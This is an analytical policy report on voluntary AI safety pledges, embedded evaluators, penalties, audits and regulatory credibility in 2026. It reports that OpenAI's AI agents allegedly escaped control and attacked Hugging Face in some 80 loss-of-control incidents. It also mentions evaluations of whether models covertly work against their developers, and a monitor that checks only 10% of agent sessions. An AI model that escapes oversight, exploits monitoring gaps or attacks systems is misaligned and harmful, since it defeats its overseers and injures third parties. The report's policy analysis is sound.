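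Another gap in the accord is that the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If a developer designs a monitor to check 10% of its AI agents' sessions for signs of hacking, and the monitor reliably does so, it is operating as intended even though the other 90% go unchecked. The accord also doesn't state how much risk is too much, so the auditor has no agreed limit to compare its findings with.

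### The case for the accord and the case against it

Supporters can point out that banks and public companies also combine internal controls with independent testing and board oversight. The National Law Review argues that a requirement to have effective, independently tested controls may stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model, because AI changes quickly. A board committee could also help when managers want to release a model despite unresolved risks, since the directors would hear about those risks from someone other than the managers.

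The accord may also have legal effects that its text doesn't mention. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. The signatories also wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was "a start" and wouldn't be the only thing they ever did.

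Critics doubt that companies will police themselves well without legal consequences. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The accord provides none of these. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump still opposes. If the accord makes a law seem less urgent, it could leave the public less protected than if the companies had signed nothing.

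Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. An auditor that hopes for more work might hesitate to publish a damaging report. The company also decides what the auditor may see, so the accord moves much of the bargaining into private talks between a developer and its evaluators. By December, two signatories had published quite different terms from these talks.

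### What signatories had done by December 2026

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the accord and the company's own pledge from September. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question them.

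Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also developing an intermediate tier, in which evaluators would see more and could publish without approval, subject to redactions. NDTV, citing Reuters, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as talks continued.

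OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, describes the assessments as a pilot, with procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. The table draws on that announcement and on two reports of the terms: thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI.

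| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
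| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms give assessors some protection. For example, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo could therefore learn of a serious problem and have to leave it out of its report, although readers might still know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

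In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and critics complained that the company gave them less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, calling Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to talk to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

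According to thezvi, OpenAI's arrangements plausibly meet the accord but not Altman's pledge. The accord requires only an independent assessment, while Altman described the access that evaluators would get. If critics punish only the breach of a specific promise, executives will learn to make vaguer ones. METR's terms also show how much the accord leaves open. METR has broad access to internal systems at Anthropic, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run.

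It isn't clear that the accord caused either arrangement. Dario Amodei and Altman had both promised embedded evaluators on September 12, more than two weeks before their companies signed the accord. OpenAI was also under pressure because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, alleging 80 loss-of-control incidents. The accord may have made it harder for OpenAI to do nothing, but so did the lawsuit and Anthropic's example.

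On December 3, government officials met all six signatories, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

| Date | Step | How firmly the companies committed |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | They "agreed" to do it |
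| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | They "agreed" to do it |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | They "committed" to it |
| January 31, 2027 | Have a board committee meet to review compliance | They "will aim" to do it |

At least one of the six companies probably still lacked an auditor in early December, since they would hardly have needed a deadline to hire one if they all had one already. The wording is weakest for the board committee, because a company whose committee first meets in March could still claim that it had aimed for January. The minimum standards have a firm date, but the White House didn't explain what they must contain, and it announced no penalty for missing any of the dates.

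### Did later pledges demand more?

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | Eight broad commitments, with no test of completion | A duty not to develop or deploy models with intolerable risk, but each company defines the limit | Four layers of control, but no limit on risk |
| **Deadline** | None | A framework by February 2025 | None at first; in December, dates up to January 31, 2027 |
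| **Evidence required** | Public reports on new models, nothing for the other seven commitments | A published framework | Reports to a board committee, which the company need not publish |
| **Checker** | None | No common checker | An outside auditor that each company chooses |
| **Consequence of a breach** | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| **Renewal date** | None; lasts until regulations cover the same issues | None; companies may revise their approach | None; regular meetings on standards |

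Of the three pledges, only the Seoul pledge requires a company to stop when a model is too dangerous. The 2026 accord has the strongest requirement for checking, since every signatory must let an outsider assess its controls. The requirements therefore didn't rise steadily from one pledge to the next. A pledge that combined both requirements would be stronger than either, because an auditor could check whether a company had stayed below a stated limit, instead of only whether its controls worked as designed.

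The 2026 accord also covers fewer companies. Six signed it, whereas 16 signed the 2023 pledge and 16 initially signed the Seoul pledge. Amazon and Microsoft signed both earlier pledges but not the accord, and no company from outside the United States signed it. The smaller group added dates within ten weeks. In models of unanimous bargaining, smaller groups agree faster, but these companies also had less to disagree about because each kept control over its own standards and auditor.

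None of the three pledges has a fixed expiry date, so companies have never had to choose between renewing one and openly letting it lapse. The US government later rescinded its 2023 executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments. All three pledges therefore formally remain in place, and it isn't obvious which one is the status quo for the next round. If Congress started from the accord, as its signatories suggest it might, the law would contain controls and audits but no duty to stop. A government that wanted such a duty would do better to start from the Seoul pledge, because most of the same companies have already accepted one there.

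## How do penalties and audits make a pledge harder to break?

None of the three pledges that companies made to governments sets a penalty for breaking it, but a government could impose one. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argue that punishing only developers that pledged to be safe and then weren't can work better than punishing every unsafe developer.

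### Punishing only those who pledged

The model is a race between two developers for a large prize, such as control of a new market. A safe developer takes precautions at every step, paying a small cost each time, and needs about 100 steps to finish. An unsafe developer never takes precautions, so it avoids that cost and moves 1.5 times as fast, but a disaster may wipe out everything it has earned. The developers split the prize if they finish together.

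The table shows what a developer earns per step on average, using the paper's formulas and main numbers.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 62 | 122 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 31 | 61 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | 15 | 0.6 |

At 20%, both developers earn more if neither takes precautions. At 60%, both would prefer that they both take precautions, but each gains by skipping them whatever the other does. At 90%, a developer does best by taking precautions if its rival does.

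Let s be an unsafe developer's speed relative to a safe one, and p the chance of disaster. Two unsafe developers collect the prize s times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so racing is better for both when p is below 1 − 1/s. Safe behaviour spreads by itself when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a safe developer then does better against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. With s = 1.5, these boundaries are 33% and 78%, and the developers need outside help only when p is between them.

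A penalty for all unsafe conduct helps in that middle zone, but it also discourages speed when the risk is below 33%, where Han and colleagues consider speed beneficial. To avoid this, a regulator would have to know the risk in advance, which is seldom possible with a new technology.

Han and colleagues therefore let the developers pledge before the race. The pledge costs a little and takes effect only if both make it, so it is a conditional commitment. Each developer follows one of five strategies:

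- Pledge, keep the pledge and punish a rival that breaks it.
- Pledge and keep the pledge, but never punish.
- Pledge and then cut corners.
- Refuse to pledge, but take precautions anyway.
- Refuse to pledge and cut corners openly.

Punishment slows a cheat down. In one example, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while the developer that punishes it slows from 1 to 0.7 and gets ahead. If punishing instead slows the punisher by 1, it stops completely, and some cheating can persist. In another version, an outside institution punishes the cheat without slowing the honest developer.

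Developers that keep their pledges drop their precautions when a rival refuses to pledge, so the rival can't exploit them. At a 60% risk, a developer that refuses ends up in an unsafe race worth 31 instead of a safe one worth 51, so it does better by pledging. At 20%, the unsafe race is worth 62, which makes refusing the better choice. As long as punishment makes cheating unprofitable, developers end up in whichever race is better for both, without a regulator having to estimate the risk.

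These results assume that every breach is detected and that punishment always slows the developer it targets. The pledge's content is fixed, so developers can't weaken it. In the model, developers learn by copying whoever earned more, which is hard to do when they need to learn from a rare catastrophe.

A more serious problem is that a disaster in the model hurts only the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues therefore count a race with a 30% chance of disaster as socially beneficial. If an accident with a powerful AI system would harm millions of outsiders, the range of conditions in which speed does more good than harm could be very small, and a government would have little reason to leave developers alone just because they had refused to pledge.

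### When a broken promise counts as deception

American law can already penalize companies for breaking some voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the FTC could similarly enforce the White House accord because the companies made their commitments in public.

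The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials. Investigators may want to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

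On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The same day, Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November, the FTC had taken no formal action against either company.

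Even if the FTC proves deception, a first case usually ends in an order rather than a fine. A company that breaks the order then faces a penalty for each violation, up to $53,088 at 2025 rates. Orders commonly last 20 years, so much of the burden on the company comes from legal fees, bad publicity and long supervision.

State attorneys general can seek penalties immediately. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. But he claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

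An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. No court had ruled on the claims when the Associated Press reported the suit.

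California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted the roughly 80 loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI reported to the state, the two OpenAI entities named as defendants would together owe about $400,000. If it counted a million customers who had seen a misleading assurance, they would owe $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices.

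Florida brought a similar case against OpenAI in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states sued in October, mainly over the chatbot's effects on children and vulnerable users. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds safeguards. This restriction would slow the company down, as the punishment does in Han and colleagues' model.

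Deception law can hold a company to what it has told the public, but if a developer makes no safety claims, a court has little to compare its conduct with.

### Laws that require a promise

California's SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The law applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The European Union instead imposes duties directly and offers its code of practice as one way to meet them.

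| Route | What triggers it | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start | Can the developer rewrite its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal deception law | A misleading claim that matters to customers | FTC | Usually an order first, then $53,088 per breach of it (2025) | Long in force | Yes, for the future |
| California's unfair competition law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Attorney general | $2,500 per violation, plus possible loss of profits | Long in force | Yes, for the future |
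| SB 53 | Not publishing or following the framework, false statements, missing incident reports | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | Yes, with published reasons within 30 days |
| RAISE Act | Missing reports or false statements | A state oversight office; the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 | Yes, but it must publish the new version |
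| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breach of the act's duties, or refusing information or access to a model | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2026, for fines | It can revise its framework, but not the duties |

Under SB 53, a developer's own framework largely determines what counts as a breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleging that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. A watchdog made an earlier allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it believed it was complying, and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

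SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from removing its promise to pause, because the company published the change and its reasons. The law penalizes breaking a framework far more than weakening it. It also doesn't require an outside audit, so the attorney general depends largely on company reports, whistleblowers and groups such as the Midas Project.

New York is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The state requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California usually allows 15 days. Faster reporting gives a company less time to settle on a convenient account, but the reports are less reliable.

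Companies cannot escape the EU code as easily by rewriting their own commitments. A signatory may revise its framework, but the AI Act still requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office can ask for documents or run its own tests on the model. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must show another way of meeting them. The Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

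A settlement can also limit a company's freedom to rewrite its pledge. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relies on a Politico report, OpenAI accepted a binding agreement when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. OpenAI could drop a promise in its own framework without asking anyone, but it presumably needs the state's consent to drop this requirement.

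### When is an early release worth the fine?

Suppose a developer can release a model a month early by skipping a test it promised to run, and the extra month is worth $50 million in profit. If it cares only about money, it keeps the promise when the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is more than $50 million. The developer has to pay only if the violation is detected and the case against it succeeds.

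The table gives the expected cost in millions of dollars, assuming a turnover of $20 billion and, for simplicity, treating the EU limit as if it were in dollars.

| Penalty | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for one violation of SB 53 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $3 million for a repeat violation of the RAISE Act | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Loss of the $50 million profit | 5 | 25 | 45 |
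| A court-ordered halt of three months, costing $150 million | 15 | 75 | 135 |
| The EU maximum of $600 million | 60 | 300 | 540 |

The state fines are too small to deter a breach that earns the developer $50 million, even if detection is certain, unless a court counts more than 50 violations of SB 53 or the developer also loses customers. Making the developer give up the profit is never enough by itself, because the developer keeps it whenever nobody catches the breach. If the developer has a 20% chance of paying, a court would have to take the $50 million profit and add a $200 million fine to deter it.

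A three-month halt deters the developer if the chance of being caught is above one in three. The maximum EU fine deters it if that chance is above 8.3%, but regulators may not impose the maximum. A fine one-tenth that size would require a chance above 83%. Delay weakens the deterrent further. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a fine that arrives after three years counts for only 73% as much as an immediate one.

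Detection can fail even in spectacular cases. OpenAI claims it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that the company then withheld details about the full set of incidents it knew of. A skipped test is harder to find than a cyberattack because it has no immediate victim to complain.

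### What an outside reviewer can find

Audits increase the chance that somebody notices a broken pledge. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews in which an independent party checks whether a company follows its own framework. Judging whether the framework is good enough would require a separate adequacy review.

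Reviews can vary greatly in depth. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues outline, one of the Big Four accounting firms examines public documents and organisation charts. The company announces only that a review took place, and doesn't delay any actions because of the findings. In the most comprehensive version, the accountants work with AI experts, interview staff and examine codebases and monitoring systems. They repeat this every 12 months and publish a summary, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. A developer could truthfully claim to have had an independent review in either case, so a pledge should specify the kind of review.

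Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior management. Published results also give rivals evidence that a competitor has adopted real safeguards, which conditional commitments such as those in Anthropic's appendix need.

Each additional person with access to a company's secrets could leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend restricting access by role, recording which files reviewers open and using secure document rooms. Reviews also take up staff time, which is harder for small developers to spare.

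Embedded evaluators, unlike a yearly reviewer, can follow the work as it happens. A reviewer who arrives in December might read about a test run in March, while an embedded evaluator could have watched the team run it. This makes it harder to race in secret, the main danger to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, evaluators can see only what their access covers.

Legal investigations can also include the evaluator. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the FTC's inquiry covers METR, which evaluates AI models. Developers may show an evaluator less if they expect prosecutors to obtain its notes. Confidentiality would encourage openness, but it would also make a penalty for a serious breach less likely.

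### Who appoints and pays the checker?

The 2026 White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor. The Cato Institute sees this as an advantage because it keeps the government from deciding who may audit and avoids the usual problems of licensing.

Evidence from another industry suggests that auditors are less truthful when the companies they check hire them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because several things changed at once, the experiment doesn't show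 how much the source of payment mattered. Auditors can also measure chimney smoke far more precisely than the risk from an AI model.

AI developers could copy the arrangement by paying into a shared fund and having an independent body assign the evaluators. This would be easier if they had a common organisation. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

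Stockbrokers also pay for FINRA, but they generally can't do business with the public without joining it. FINRA can fine and expel them, and a federal agency supervises its work. An AI standards body would lack this power if developers could leave after a bad result and release their models anyway. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including mandatory repairs and a clear division of responsibilities.

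Two other proposals would give developers less control over who checks them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. This legal duty would prevent a company from withdrawing access when the findings became inconvenient, although the company might still choose a friendly evaluator. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find flaws, but also reasons to exaggerate them and to learn trade secrets.

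California lawmakers have tried to regulate the organizations that audit AI systems and certify their developers. As drafted in 2025, AB 1405 required auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency and gave people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. The first version of SB 813 let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and gave certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence would have given developers a reason to pay for certification, but a lenient certifier could have attracted the most customers, so the state would have had to watch the certifiers closely.

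### Four tests from investment agreements

American officials face a similar problem when a foreign investment could threaten national security. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can allow a deal if the company accepts certain restrictions. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by a former committee official. The former official concludes that the AI safety pact leaves it to others to create these conditions.

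A safety pledge can be tested with four questions. Would the promised steps reduce the risk? Could an outsider tell whether the company took them? Can someone keep checking? Would breaking the pledge harm the company enough to deter it?

| | Effective | Verifiable | Monitorable | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | Only if the company promised something useful | For factual claims, but hardly for aims | Mostly after a complaint or incident | Orders and state penalties |
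| SB 53 | Depends on the developer's framework | Where the framework is precise | Through company reports | Yes, but with small fines |
| EU code and AI Act | The law requires companies to reduce systemic risks | The AI Office can demand documents and test models | Yes, with yearly reassessments | Yes, with large fines |
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | Only if the company acts on the findings | Within the agreed access | Yes, while access lasts | Mainly through publicity |

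The EU rules are the strongest as written, but the Commission gained its power to fine only in August 2026 and will need skilled staff and political support to use it. Combining mechanisms would also help. If the developer in the earlier example faced the EU maximum with a 5% chance of paying, it would expect to lose $30 million and would still release early. An embedded evaluator that raised the chance of paying to 20% would increase the expected loss to $120 million.

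### Would companies promise less?

A company that expects punishment for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer promises three months of outside testing for each model and does no testing when it breaks that promise. If it complies 40% of the time without a penalty, models get an average of 1.2 months of testing. With a penalty, it might promise only two months and comply 90% of the time, which raises the average to 1.8 months. But if it promised one month and complied at the same 90% rate, the average would be 0.9 months, and the public would be worse off than without the penalty.

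The response to the EU code suggests that enforcement doesn't always deter companies from signing. In *The Week in AI Governance*, thezvi reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and others agreed to sign, and that xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused the whole code. The AI Act probably explains much of this result, because companies that didn't sign would still have had to comply with it. Fewer companies might have signed a purely voluntary pledge with penalties.

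In Han and colleagues' model, refusing to pledge is informative because others can see who hasn't pledged and respond. This works only if the response hurts the developer that refused. Customers might avoid that developer, but they might also prefer its faster releases. President Trump's system of government tests for powerful models is voluntary, and Just Security points out that such a regime can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". The companies most likely to refuse may also be the ones that most need supervision.

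A law can limit the loss by setting a minimum. SB 53 does this for the subjects a framework must cover but lets developers choose the thresholds, so a framework can cover every required subject and still demand little. The AI Act goes further because its duty to reduce systemic risk doesn't depend on what a company promises. Even then, a developer has little reason to promise more than the minimum if every additional promise creates a new way to get fined.

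Enforcement can also discourage companies from disclosing problems. Bonta cited incidents that OpenAI had reported to his office, and other developers may conclude that it is safer not to look for incidents or not to count them. A regulator can counter this by punishing hidden incidents more harshly than reported ones. If the penalty is $10 million either way and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, hiding it costs the company only $2 million on average. If the penalty for a hidden incident is instead $100 million, hiding it costs $20 million on average, and the company does better to report it and pay $10 million.

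## Can regulators bind themselves?

A fine deters a developer only if the developer expects the law behind it to last. Developers also need to expect a safety standard to last before they will spend money on safety. Suppose a testing facility costs $40 million and brings in $10 million a year, starting now, for as long as a safety standard applies. With a discount factor of 0.9, the facility is worth $100 million if the standard lasts forever. If there is a 20% chance each year that the government will drop the standard, the facility is worth only about $36 million, and the developer won't build it.

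### Why a well-meaning regulator changes course

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) argues that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at every moment than by following a rule. This holds even if the government knows exactly what its policies will do and its aims never change.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" includes the example of a flood plain where, for society's sake, nobody should build. Once houses are there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so unless a law forbids building there, they build the houses and the government then builds the dams and levees.

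The problem arises because people act on what they expect the government to do later. In the simplest version, people's first decision, x₁, depends on the policy they expect in the second period, π₂. A government that could commit to π₂ in advance would account for its effect on x₁, but one that waits until the second period finds x₁ already settled and considers only π₂'s later effects. The two policies are the same only if expectations about π₂ don't influence x₁, or if changing x₁ would make no difference to society. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government isn't being short-sighted, since it may weigh the entire future correctly.

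An AI regulator could face the same problem. Suppose ten developers have two years to meet a security standard, at a cost of 20 each. Enforcing the standard on the due date is worth 40 to the public, but each developer that isn't ready must withdraw its models, which costs the public 10. The regulator enforces the standard if all ten are ready, but postpones it if none are, because enforcement would then cost the public 100 for a benefit of 40. A developer that expects the others to be unprepared therefore saves 20 by not preparing either. If the regulator couldn't postpone, and losing its models would cost a developer more than 20, all ten would be ready and none would have to withdraw its models.

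Threats to regulate have a similar weakness. If voluntary controls cost a company $10 million and a law would cost it $50 million, adopting the controls pays only if this makes the law at least 20 percentage points less likely. The company must therefore believe that the government will legislate if companies misbehave and hold back if they don't, but a minister can't promise that the next parliament will hold back.

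### An order that lasted less than 15 months

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Among other things, it required companies to report information, including red-teaming results, to the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. He didn't need a vote in Congress, and because he had campaigned on repealing the order, keeping it would probably have hurt him politically more than revoking it.

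This differs slightly from the problem Kydland and Prescott described, because the new president had different aims from the old one. But they also point out that people change their plans when they expect a new administration. A developer in 2024 had good reason to avoid building anything expensive that would be worthwhile only if the order survived the election.

Although the order is no longer in force, California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier AI, both use its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An order can therefore leave a precedent for later negotiations even if it doesn't last.

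### A deadline moved days before it arrived

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the original deadlines as August 2026 and August 2027. An amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, and moved them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

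According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers gave two reasons: technical standards were late, and member states were slow to set up national authorities. This partly fits the example of the ten developers, since the duties had become harder to enforce as the date approached. But companies hadn't simply refused to prepare, since without the standards even a willing company couldn't be sure what would count as compliance.

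The delay will also have a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that releases a recruitment tool in 2027 and leaves its design alone may never have to meet them. This exemption does not cover systems for public authorities.

Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of making the duties begin when the standards are ready, so nobody can delay the duties by writing standards slowly. Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension. However, the original dates were also fixed, and when they were extended, companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year the act is due to take full effect.

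The EU postponed the duties it places on high-risk systems, but not those on general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier safety. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026. The postponement is therefore evidence that the EU will move a deadline, but not that it has given up on regulating frontier AI.

### Self-policing and pending bills

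In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order explicitly rules out using this system to require licences or approval. The White House accord followed in September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration had repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation in favour of what the president called "tremendous self-policing". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was still considering making the framework binding, but companies had little reason to fear a law because the president had repeatedly said he didn't want one.

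Members of Congress were working on stricter rules. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The table compares four other proposals, using the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

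| Proposal | What the government could do | Limit on the government |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown | It must first consult Commerce and intelligence officials |
| American AI Security Act | Review a model before release and recommend changes, which the developer must generally make first | 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension; if the government doesn't finish the review in time, the developer may release the model |
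| Anthropic's draft | Halt a model that could soon cause mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Only the Commerce Department can act, and only through a federal judge |

The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats would still need many Republican votes to override a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

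The bills were still changing. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and might proceed without her Republican co-author. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass his Kill Switch Act before the end of the year. Congress had passed none of these bills by December 3, when officials met the accord's signatories and agreed on dates for voluntary controls.

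A company's chance of facing a federal law now depends mainly on elections and on whether another serious incident occurs, rather than on whether the company keeps the accord. The threat of legislation therefore gives any single company only a weak reason to comply.

### What it costs to undo a rule

| Device | What a government must do to undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president signs another order | A new president may want to revoke it |
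| Statute | The legislature passes a new law | Officials can enforce it weakly without repealing it |
| Independent agency | Replace its members or change the law that created it | Its independence may exist mainly on paper |
| Fixed review date | Miss the date, or hold an empty review | A review need not change anything |
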